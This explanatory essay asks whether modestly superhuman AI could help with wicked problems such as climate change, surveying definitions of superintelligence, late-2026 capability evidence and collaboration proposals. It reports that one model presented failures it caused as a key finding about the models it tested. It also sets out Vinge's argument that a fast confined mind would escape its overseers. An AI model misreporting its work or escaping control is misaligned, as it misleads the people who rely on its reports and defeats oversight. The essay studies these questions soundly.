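# Weak superintelligence and wicked problems: could moderately superhuman AI help humanity?

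## What is meant by weak or intermediate superintelligence?

Weak superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that does most cognitive work modestly better than the best people do. Most discussions of superintelligence concern a stronger system, one about as far ahead of people as people are ahead of mice. The weaker kind attracts interest because it might help with problems that have defeated people, such as climate change, and might still be close enough to human ability that people could follow its reasoning and correct it. Whether one system can offer both depends partly on what the terms mean, and writers have used them in incompatible ways since 1993.

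Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Superintelligence is more capable than that. Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend, and it gets harder once the makers can no longer check the AI's output.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in the 1960s, in a passage that the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quotes at length in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since this includes designing machines, it could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided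 that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is an early statement of the alignment problem. Because Good starts with a machine that is already far ahead of people, he doesn't address the period in which AI is only a little better than its makers.

### Fast minds and better minds

The first meaning of "weak" comes from the same essay by Vinge, who used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks much faster than a human. The term doesn't imply a small lead. Vinge was arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine a superhuman machine and use its results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Each hour for the masters would give the prisoner about 114 years. Vinge argued that, given years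 of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with a way out.

Vinge used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. He conceded that nobody can say precisely what such a mind would be like, but he illustrated the idea by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. If it would not, then some thoughts are beyond a given kind of mind however long it thinks, and the same could be true of people. Vinge believed that strong superhumanity was the better basis for predicting the future. He used the weak kind mainly to warn that even a mind no deeper than ours would escape confinement.

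The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) made the same division in *FAQ*, an entry written for a mailing list of technological optimists, under the name still in use. Weak superintelligence is what you would get by running a human-like brain at an accelerated clock speed, perhaps after copying a person onto a computer. At a thousand times the normal speed, such a mind would have a thousand times as many thoughts in a given period, and the outside world would seem very slow to it. Strong superintelligence is both faster and better in kind, a difference the entry illustrates with the dog example again. This older meaning of "weak", a human-like mind that is only faster, is the speed sense.

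Bostrom added that the line between the two "may, however, not be at all clear-cut". He did not say why, but one possible reason is that people can do things dogs can't. A sped-up dog would still be a dog because dogs do not write things down, build instruments or study brains. A person sped up a thousandfold could do all of these, and might use the extra time to build a mind that is better as well as faster. The dog comparison therefore shows less about people than it first appears to.

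In 1998, Bostrom counted a mind as superintelligent only if it was *far* better than the most gifted people at almost everything, from science to social skills and general wisdom. Under that definition, an AI slightly better than the best people is not a superintelligence of any sort.

### Kinds and degrees

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaced the pair with three kinds, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on jobs that divide into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, though it need not be better or faster at the things people already do. Bostrom also distinguished a system's direct reach, the tasks it can do immediately,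 from its indirect reach, the tasks it could do after building something else. The three kinds differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others, and this blurs the distinction between them as it did in 1998.

None of these kinds of superiority specifies how large the lead is. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI+ and then to AI++, because each system can help design a better successor. An AI with a modest lead is AI+ but not yet AI++, though that range is very wide.

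*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, rates AI systems by comparing their performance with that of people. An "emerging" system is about equal to an unskilled person, a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Each rating applies either to a narrow task or to a wide range of tasks, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow. The superhuman level has no upper limit, so it includes AI that is slightly better than the best people as well as AI that is vastly better. The scale is therefore useful for identifying when weak superintelligence has arrived, but not when AI has moved beyond it.

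### Newman's intermediate stage

The software engineer Steve Newman named the lower end of that range in the GPT-4-era essay *Intermediate Superintelligence*. Newman uses the term for the stage when AI first becomes a little better than people at nearly every task of economic importance. A footnote narrows this to complex, open-ended work in the real world, such as designing better AIs. Newman gives two reasons to consider this stage as well as the endgame. First, people need to be able to manage systems smarter than themselves by the time it arrives. Second, this is when they will get real practice at doing so, and when misbehaviour may be serious enough to alarm governments but still repairable.

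Newman argues that a modest lead in ability can compound over a complex job. People break such a job into subtasks, and keep breaking those down until each is simple enough to do in a single intuitive step. A less able worker loses something at every layer. If a programmer plans twice as many steps as a better programmer would need, and takes twice as long over each one, the project takes four times as long. The resulting program may also take four times as long to run if it has twice as many components and each uses twice as much processing time.

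Large projects have many more than two layers, and Newman expects the losses to compound across all of them. If a worker is better by a factor *r* at each of *n* layers, the advantage over the whole job is *rⁿ*. A factor of two gives Newman's fourfold advantage over two layers and a 32-fold advantage over five. For weak superintelligence, the relevant case is a small *r*. A worker only 1.2 times as fast at each of ten layers finishes the whole job in about a sixth of the time.

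Newman illustrates the choice of plan with an old puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles per hour, while a fly travels back and forth between their front wheels at 15 miles per hour until they meet. The task is to find how far the fly travels. One method is to work out the first leg (12 miles), notice that each leg is a fifth as long as the one before, and sum the infinite series. A shorter method is to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. A solver who takes the long route and does not know the formula for the series may never finish. A small gain in ability can therefore move a task from impossible to easy, and Newman suggests that this helps explain the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

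Newman points out that a story told about the puzzle fits the theory badly. Someone posed the puzzle to the mathematician John von Neumann, who answered at once. The questioner assumed that von Neumann knew the trick, but he replied that he had summed the series. Enough speed at each step can make up for a poor plan, which is another reason to doubt that speed and quality can be cleanly separated.

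The model applies only where ability is the bottleneck, which limits what people can hope for from a modest lead. An assembly-line worker cannot work faster than the line moves, and an AI researcher has to wait for expensive training runs. If a ten-month project is half thinking and half waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks six times faster cuts the thinking to under a month, but the project still takes nearly six. Newman did not know whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI development. The answer depends on whether progress there comes from a long series of small results, each needed for the next, or whether people keep missing breakthroughs that their existing data would already support.

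The size of *r* is also uncertain. Newman expects superintelligent AI to have its greatest effect on complex, difficult and novel problems, because these have the most layers. But he also observes that computers have a smaller lead in more open-ended fields. They are vastly better than people at multiplication. They beat the best chess players nearly every time, but could not do so after giving away a queen. When Newman wrote, they had no lead in writing novels or engineering software. That may have been temporary, and coding has since become one of the things that models do best. Alternatively, complexity may grow so fast in open-ended work that no system can do much better than a talented person. A lead of only 2 per cent at each layer compounds to about 22 per cent over ten layers, which would be a welcome improvement but not superintelligence. Newman thought it was too soon to tell which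 possibility was right.

### Cases that strain the definitions

A mind like a good physicist's, running at a thousand times normal speed, would do a year's thinking in under nine hours and a forty-year career's worth in about two weeks. It is the standard example of weak superintelligence in the speed sense, but it doesn't fit the definition based on a modest lead, because the size of its lead depends on the task. Its advantage is enormous on work that needs only thought. It has almost none in a negotiation or a clinical trial, because the other side still talks, and patients still recover, at the ordinary rate. Newman gives the example of a customer support agent, who can converse only as fast as the customer.

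A million copies of one expert raise the question of what to count as the system. Each copy is human-level, but together they may be a collective superintelligence of unknown strength. Newman imagines a million Einsteins on a single project and expects diminishing returns, since they would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results. *Superintelligence 5* points to communication overhead and to tasks that do not divide. For example, ten people looking for one fact on the internet find it only a little sooner than one person, while one person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time. It also suggests one possible advantage of groups, which is that their members bring different knowledge and approaches. Identical copies would lack this advantage unless somebody deliberately made them differ.

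The history of science offers some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In the discussion under the guide, a commenter, PhilGoetz, reported that he had counted significant advances on four lists and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, because a field can read and absorb only so much. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them had worked on graphene, the one-atom-thick form of carbon, where many laboratories could do the first experiments but the later ones were extremely hard. The count was unpublished, and both explanations fit it. Still, the count is a reason not to assume that a million experts do a million times the work of one. Such a collection should also be compared with a large human institution, which already does many things that no individual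 could.

A system that is superhuman at mathematics but poor at judging research is an awkward case for every scale. DeepMind's researchers would rate it superhuman at the narrow skill and much lower overall. Newman's criterion rules it out because a system must exceed people at almost all tasks to qualify. Yet it could be a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's later sense, which requires only feats that people cannot manage and allows the system to be worse than people at ordinary work. The same system can therefore rank above the best human minds under one definition and below AGI under another.

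From here on, weak superintelligence means AI that is modestly better than the best people at most cognitive work, whether the advantage comes from speed, numbers or better thinking. Intermediate superintelligence, as Newman defines it, is the stage at which such AI begins to appear. Vinge's and Bostrom's older meaning is always labelled "the speed sense". Strong superintelligence means an intellect of a quality that no human mind could match, however fast that mind ran. These definitions fit the question people now ask, whether a small lead could be useful and manageable. The speed sense fits it less well because it includes a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than the people overseeing it, which is not a small lead.

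### Where models stand in late 2026

A lopsided AI mathematician now exists. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value, and many mathematicians regarded it as the most important open problem in their field. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several proof-checkers.

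Claude worked with Alpöge on the proof. Alpöge describes guiding the search out of a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). No one has a version that a person could sensibly read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

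Results have been different for ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been testing whether models could take over its own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get, and made one attempt without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. That is a failing mark, because an editor would have sent back every piece.

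The models' mistakes are more informative than the score. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's house style. Hong and colleagues found the models better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgment. One simple charting task had already been dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time and Epoch now partly automates that step.

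Newer models took the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met Epoch's employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models recycled existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important results, and they rated their own output above better work by people. The study is small, all its tasks come from one organisation, and it did not test what a model and an employee could do together. Still, its standard was a competent employee, and weak superintelligence would have to outperform the best people in the field.

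Other evidence supports this, though AI is improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional did. The best agent managed 2.5% of them when the index came out, and Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for a later model, Fable 5. An intelligence explosion would require AI to take over AI research itself, and Owen (2026) reports in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that early evidence indicates it can't yet do this.

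In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, counts an AI as AGI if it matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there and tries to identify what is still missing. When he asked the model to rebuild a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, its version was accurate but joyless. When he told it to make the course beautiful, it produced a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it noticed none of them itself. Mollick was unsure whether to blame the model, a difference in taste or the instructions.

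### One level or many

Assigning an AI a single level assumes that its abilities rise more or less together. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks into one such number, which hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the scores down by field and gives that model 166 overall, a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. Differences can be larger on real tasks than these small gaps suggest. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the overall index but stood 17 points apart on Epoch's real tasks. Benchmarks favour clean questions with answers that a program can grade, so the index doesn't capture much of the unevenness that an employer would notice.

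The unevenness also changes what the intermediate stage would look like. Newman's threshold requires a modest lead at almost all meaningful tasks, so an AI reaches it only when its weaker abilities catch up, and by then its stronger ones will be further ahead. An AI that has just become slightly better than the best people at judging research may be so far ahead in mathematics that nobody can follow its proofs. The capability gap, meaning how far an AI's ability exceeds that of the people who direct and check it, would then depend on the task. The same person might supervise the AI comfortably on one task and be unable to on another.

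It is also difficult to predict which weaknesses will last. In February 2026, the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how it failed. The dullest task, moving a finished article from one website to another, went about as badly as any because the agent made up the footnotes. Ho concluded that when AI masters one part of a job, another part becomes the difficult one, often a part that nobody had thought to list. For example, if AI wrote better interview questions than Epoch's staff, the hard part would become asking a good follow-up during the conversation. The claim that AI is now modestly better than people at most cognitive work depends on a list of that work, and such lists have so far repeatedly proved incomplete.

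## What makes a problem wicked, and how much of that could greater intelligence change?

People most hope that weak superintelligence will help with wicked problems. These are social problems with no definitive formulation, no point at which anyone can declare them finished, and no solution that all parties would call correct. A tame problem, by contrast, has a clear statement and a test that shows when someone has solved it.

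The design theorist Horst Rittel introduced the idea of wicked problems at a seminar in 1967. The organiser wanted to know what the American space programme could teach people working on urban problems, and Rittel responded with ten differences between scientific and social problems. He and the urban planner Melvin Webber published a slightly revised list in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973). They used "wicked" to mean tricky or malignant, not immoral.

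### Rittel and Webber's ten properties

Three of the ten properties concern a lack of knowledge. Every wicked problem is essentially unique, so a planner cannot assume that a policy that worked elsewhere will work again. Nobody can list all the possible solutions, so nobody can show that the best one is under discussion. Every wicked problem can also be a symptom of another. Street crime may result partly from unemployment, for example, and unemployment partly from bad schools, which makes it hard to know where to intervene.

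Four more come from conflicts of values. Solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and people judge them by different standards. There is no definitive formulation, because how people describe a problem depends on what they want done about it. The problem can also be explained in several ways, and the explanation people choose suggests the remedy. Someone who blames street crime on a lack of police will want to hire more, while someone who blames unemployment will want to create jobs. Finally, there is no stopping rule. Planners stop when they run out of time or money, or when they think the result is good enough, and other people may disagree that it is.

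The last three concern decisions that nobody can test or undo. A solution has no immediate test and no ultimate one, because its effects continue for years. Each attempt is a "one-shot operation", because it permanently changes the situation. A city that builds a motorway through a neighbourhood can't find out what would have happened otherwise, and can't easily restore the neighbourhood. Planners also have "no right to be wrong", because their mistakes have lasting effects on other people's lives, whereas a scientist can propose a theory that turns out to be false without doing any harm.

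Proving a theorem is different in almost every respect. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis stayed the same however long mathematicians worked on it. They agreed on what would count as a proof, a computer could check each step, and failed attempts hurt nobody. A proof also doesn't need anyone's consent to be correct. The hypothesis was one of the hardest problems in mathematics, but it was still "tame" in the sense that the only thing missing was the ability to solve it.

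Many planners imagined a permanent system of governance that would search for goals, forecast changes, invent strategies, simulate their consequences and correct its own errors. Rittel and Webber thought such a system was unattainable and questioned whether it was even desirable. Peter Levine, in *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, observes that it would have taken an enormous amount of labour in 1973, but that many people now imagine AI works this way or soon will. AI may weaken the objection that nobody could build the system. But whether the system is desirable depends partly on who chooses its goals, and a better system does not settle that.

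### Climate change as a "super wicked" problem

In *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (2012), Levin, Cashore and colleagues thought that the 1973 list fitted most policy problems, and added four features to identify a harder class. Climate change is their main example. One feature is that time is running out. In most political disputes, the losing side can try again, as American supporters of universal health care did after their defeat in 1993. With climate change, a later attempt may come after the damage is done, and how much the atmosphere will warm is not open to negotiation.

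Another feature is that the people trying to solve the problem also cause it. In the United States, homes produced about 17 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions and passenger vehicles another 20 per cent, so even committed campaigners contribute. No central authority is strong enough to impose a solution on all the countries, industries and levels of government involved.

The fourth feature is that policies discount the future irrationally. Levin and colleagues compare this to a smoker who knows the risks but keeps putting off quitting, because each time the chosen day comes, the craving is immediate and the illness is still distant. Governments likewise adopt targets that require little of them now, and as the deadline approaches, the short-term costs look as large as before. A smoker who understands this can pay a friend on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, and Levin and colleagues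 wanted governments to find similar ways to bind themselves.

None of these features is a lack of knowledge. Levin and colleagues considered climate science well developed, yet emissions were still accelerating after 20 years of international effort. Auld, Bernstein and colleagues later applied the same four features to COVID-19 in *Managing pandemics as super wicked problems*.

### Is wickedness a matter of degree?

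Rittel and Webber considered nearly all public policy issues wicked. If they were right, the label can't help anyone decide which problems to take to an AI. Alford and Head (2017), in *Wicked and less wicked problems*, argue that some problems are more wicked than others. They also consider "solving" such problems an impossible and perhaps unnecessary standard. They would rather ask whether a policy makes progress or helps people manage the problem better. By that standard, an AI that reduced the harm from climate change would be useful even if nobody could ever call the problem solved.

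ANZSOG's *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), which summarizes a paper for public servants, describes two scales. The first runs from problems whose nature and solution are both clear, through those where only the solution is unknown, to those where neither is known. The second describes the people involved, who may share their knowledge and want similar things, hold different pieces of the knowledge but broadly agree, or be divided in both knowledge and interests.

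Alford and Head also list six conditions that make a problem more wicked. Four are about knowledge: the problem is technically complex, the answer is unknowable, different people hold different parts of the knowledge, or the way they frame the problem gives some facts too much attention. The other two are conflicting interests and an unequal distribution of power, which lets strong parties overwhelm weak ones. A more intelligent adviser could clearly help with most of the first four, but it is much less clear how it could help with the last two.

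A 2026 paper by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco similarly separates the complexity of a system from the disagreements among the people with a stake in it. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) illustrates this distinction with the COVID-19 pandemic. Allocating hospital resources was complex but not very controversial, so it mainly required analysis and modelling. Rules on remote work were simpler but divided people, so officials had to work with the different sides. Managing the pandemic's effect on mental health was both complex and controversial. The hospital example doesn't fit its category neatly, though, because somebody has to decide which patient gets the last bed.

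Other critics would drop the concept. The philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems*, call "wicked" a dramatic label without clear conditions for its use. Depending on how one reads the ten properties, every social problem is wicked or almost none is. They also think Rittel and Webber had a misleading picture of science. Problems in the natural sciences can also be hard to define and test, and social scientists have become better at testing policies. Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, for example, shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for field experiments on reducing poverty. Such experiments weaken the claim that planners can never learn by trial and error, at least for policies that researchers can try in some villages and not others.

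Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, argue that a problem's difficulty comes from the political distance between the people who deal with it, meaning their differences in ideas, interests, institutions and practices. A problem becomes intractable only when these people keep so far apart that they can't reach even partial answers. Turnbull and Hoppe recommend working on smaller questions within the problem until some action becomes possible. If they are right, an AI could make a problem easier by bringing people closer together, or by finding questions on which their differences don't matter. *Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* defends the original view that wicked and tame problems differ in type, but it also treats wickedness as arising from how people perceive and respond to problems.

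### What a more intelligent adviser could change

Climate policy includes problems of all these sorts, and some of them are tame. The computer scientist María Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of coordinating the direction of the turbines in a wind farm to produce as much energy as possible. The goal is clear and engineers can measure the result. Whether to build the wind farm there at all is a different kind of problem, because the people who live nearby may not want it.

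An AI adviser would help most with knowledge. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is hard to estimate partly because of feedbacks such as clouds and water vapour. According to Pérez-Ortiz, these feedbacks roughly double or triple the temperature response to greenhouse gases. Better models could narrow the range of estimates. Arrhenius and Roussos point out that this seemingly technical work has moral and political consequences.

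An AI adviser could also take in more information than any person can. Levine describes integrated assessment models, which estimate the costs and benefits of climate policies. They combine thousands of findings on subjects from deforestation in Brazil to tax credits in Germany. Researchers have built these models over half a century, and nobody understands more than a tiny part of the data and methods behind them. An AI modestly better than the best economists, with time to read everything, might find errors no one has noticed.

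However, better analysis can point to policies that are themselves politically disputed. Pérez-Ortiz cites a study of Earth4All, a computer model of the world's social and environmental systems. Of 21 global policies its developers proposed, six accounted for most of the improvement, and changes in energy, inequality and poverty mattered most. A result like this could save a lot of wasted effort, but inequality is also one of the things people disagree about most.

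The adviser would also have to foresee how people respond to a policy. Pérez-Ortiz argues that AI methods usually assume fixed goals and a stable system, and uses self-driving cars to show what can go wrong. Automation cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21 per cent on average, but it also makes travel easier, which is estimated to increase driving by 2 to 47 per cent. Over their full life cycle, self-driving electric cars may emit about 8 per cent more than ordinary electric cars. The problem here is narrow goals more than limited intelligence, since human researchers spotted the effect. A more capable adviser told to consider total emissions should spot more such effects. Preventing the extra journeys would still require something like a road charge, and a government would have to decide who pays it.

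The problem of who pays for cutting emissions is simple to describe. Suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, that one country suffers 2 per cent of this, and that avoiding the tonne would cost that country $40. The world would gain $60 on balance, but the country would spend $40 to save itself $2. A government that cares only about its own citizens will wait for others to act, and the others have the same reason to wait. Even if an AI estimated these figures more accurately and every government believed them, the incentives would be the same. A treaty could make every country better off, but no authority can force a country to sign, and governments will dispute whether to divide the cost by population, wealth or past emissions.

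An adviser could clarify that dispute without settling it. It could work out what each rule would cost each country, correct false claims, and suggest compromises that nobody had thought of, an ability that experiments on AI mediation have begun to test. It could not show that past emissions matter more than present wealth unless such questions have right answers. Levine suggests that if there is a correct moral rule, such as maximising total welfare, a computer could apply it and might be less biased than people. But people have not agreed on the rule, and Levine doubts that good moral reasoning works like an algorithm. If values are only preferences, a computer could try to satisfy as many of them as possible, but some people want very bad things, so it is not obvious that this would make the world better.

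Irreversible decisions would remain a problem even for an excellent adviser. Simulations and small trials can rule out some bad policies, but there is only one atmosphere, and the full results of a decision may take decades to appear. A government can't wait fifty years to see whether a fifty-year plan works, so the advice is also hard to check, unlike a mathematical proof, which a proof-checker can verify before anyone relies on it.

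### Is intelligence what these problems lack?

Joshua Newman and Brian Head (2017), in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, examined the debates over climate change, genetically modified food and hydraulic fracturing. Scientific knowledge is central to all three, but they concluded that more information was unlikely to be enough to resolve such problems. Their conclusion is evidence against expecting too much from better analysis, but weaker evidence about the limits of intelligence, because an intelligent adviser can invent things as well as supply information.

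In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes estimating the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He borrows the idea from economics, where the amount an extra worker or machine adds to production depends on what else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. A single copy might have only a modest lead in quality of thought, but the speed and number of copies go well beyond weak superintelligence.

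Amodei lists five things that could limit even this system. The outside world is slow, because cells grow and people reply at their own pace. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few experimental results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so a powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now. Physical laws set absolute limits. Humans also impose constraints, including through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power, which works well as a technology. This example is awkward for climate policy, because the world has had this low-carbon source of electricity for decades and people have often chosen not to build it.

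He expects the other factors to hold AI back at first, but then expects AI to find ways around many of them, for example by building instruments to collect missing data or helping to improve the clinical trial system. In biology, he thinks more talented researchers could make major discoveries at least ten times as fast. A tiny number of people make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

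This is good evidence that ability limits progress in biology. The evidence carries over more easily to climate technology than to climate negotiations, where one person's insight achieves little until others agree to it. Amodei himself wrote in a January 2026 essay, described in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that it was unclear whether social and political systems were mature enough for the power AI would bring.

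The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) are more sceptical in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent agents. They call intelligence a slippery concept and divide it into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They argue that people owe their power to tools, not to raw intelligence. An AI climate adviser could therefore be extremely capable but have no power to close a coal plant. Giving it that power would be a political decision, and the people who oppose closing the plant would oppose that too. The distinction is less sharp if a capable system can gain power by persuading people or earning money.

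Good advice also takes time to have an effect. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures describe an early stage of adoption, but replacing power stations and heating systems takes much longer than learning to use a chatbot, however good the plan is.

A draft book chapter, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), focuses on coordination. Problems such as climate change and poverty persist partly because many parties act in their own short-term interest, and somebody has to persuade them to act differently. A superintelligent AI would need to find a solution that works, that everyone finds morally acceptable, and that people can carry out in time. The author thinks such a solution may not exist. The author also has doubts about whether AI could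 reach superintelligence soon. Recent progress has weakened those doubts, but the coordination argument does not depend on them. The argument is weakest in requiring a solution acceptable to everyone. Governments regularly pass laws that some of their citizens hate, and a climate policy needs only enough support to survive.

Levine, by contrast, expects that people will be able to ask AI for answers to wicked problems, because similar institutions already deal with disagreements about values. He compares an AI model to a market, a legal system or a scientific discipline, each of which combines many people's contributions into results that no individual could produce. When he asked ChatGPT about this, it answered that AI cannot choose values legitimately, but Levine attributes such refusals to developers' choices. He worries that people will accept AI's answers because they are quick and cheap,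 and will lose something valuable when they stop deciding for themselves.

### Removing the conflict or restating the problem

Technology can sometimes remove the cause of a conflict, so that an adviser doesn't have to settle it. In the example above, a country would not pay $40 to avoid a tonne of emissions that does it $2 of damage, and it would not pay $20 either. If a new technology brought the cost below $2, the country would act without a treaty, and if clean energy were cheaper than coal, even a government that did not care about the climate would prefer it. The draft chapter accepts that AI might find a cheap remedy for climate change that is easy to put into practice, but sees a significant chance that it will not. A modest lead in ability could be enough to find such a remedy if the lead compounds over the many steps of designing a better battery or reactor, as Steve Newman's model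 of complex work suggests.

Technology may also leave part of the conflict unresolved or start a new one. Cheap solar power does not compensate coal miners, or countries that have already lost land to the sea. If there were a cheap way to cool the planet, countries would then have to agree on the temperature. Waiting for technology is also risky. Levin and colleagues argue that governments put off action partly because they believe cheaper technology will arrive. Hopes for AI can have the same effect. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who argued in 2024 for committing fully to AI data centres because the world would not meet its climate goals anyway.

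Another reply is that some problems look wicked only because people state them vaguely. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) make this case about problems in AI development in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*. They separate facts from values. A problem that is largely about facts should have a near-optimal solution if people agree on how to score the outcomes. For example, engineers know how to build good water and sewer systems for a city. Designing a mass-transit system is harder because it involves many more choices, each with good and bad consequences. Somebody still has to pay for the sewers, so a problem can have a political side and be tame if people broadly agree on what they want.

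Leech and colleagues think that one of their ten problems, overcoming the technical limitations of AI, is not wicked, because researchers can test their solutions against objective criteria. Problems that directly involve values, such as aligning AI with human goals or governing it, are more likely to be wicked, because people who want democracy and people who want a surveillance state will count different inventions as progress.

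This method works up to a point for climate policy. "Keep warming below 2 °C at the lowest total cost" is a precise problem, and a capable AI could make a lot of progress on it. But somebody has to choose the limit, and minimizing the total cost doesn't take into account who bears it. "Keep warming below 1.5 °C, with the richest countries paying most" is just as precise and has a different answer, so people would still disagree about which problem to solve. Making the problem precise is still useful, because negotiators can see exactly what they disagree about and what each option would cost.

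Intelligence might help with coordination too. Levin and colleagues warn against sweeping policies that require everyone to change at once, because these either fail to win support or cause a shock that undermines them. They prefer measures that start small, are hard to reverse and gain supporters as they spread. A clean energy subsidy, for example, might do this if it creates companies and jobs that later governments do not want to lose. An AI could propose and compare many more such measures than a ministry could. Someone with authority would still have to take the first step, but a single city or country can do that without waiting for the rest of the world to agree.

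## What kinds of collaboration have been proposed?

If greater intelligence would help with only some parts of a wicked problem, it matters how people and AI divide the work. Since 1993, writers have proposed several ways to divide it, which differ in what the AI does, who makes the decisions, how capable the AI may become, and what stops it from exceeding that limit.

### People and AI thinking together

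In 1993, Vinge described "intelligence amplification", or improving people's abilities by combining them with computers instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was already happening, mostly without its developers noticing. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He expected amplification to be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI alone, because the human half of the team already exists and works.

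Vinge proposed collaborations in which the computer supplies what the person lacks. Chess programs could already beat almost everyone, and he suggested letting teams of people and computers into tournaments to find out whether a person using a program could play better than the program alone. Organisers later took up the idea. He also wanted users to guide decision-support software as much as it informs them, rather than treat it as an oracle. For groups, he imagined software with its own rules of order, which would keep a meeting on its subject and separate the members' expertise from their egos.

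A person makes the decisions in all these cases. Vinge set no limit on how capable the combination could become, since he was looking for a route to superhuman intelligence. He had hoped to find this route clearly safer, but could not conclude that it was. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because evolution has left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign. The worry about an elite also applies to a company or government with exclusive use of a weak superintelligence, even if the AI does exactly what it is told.

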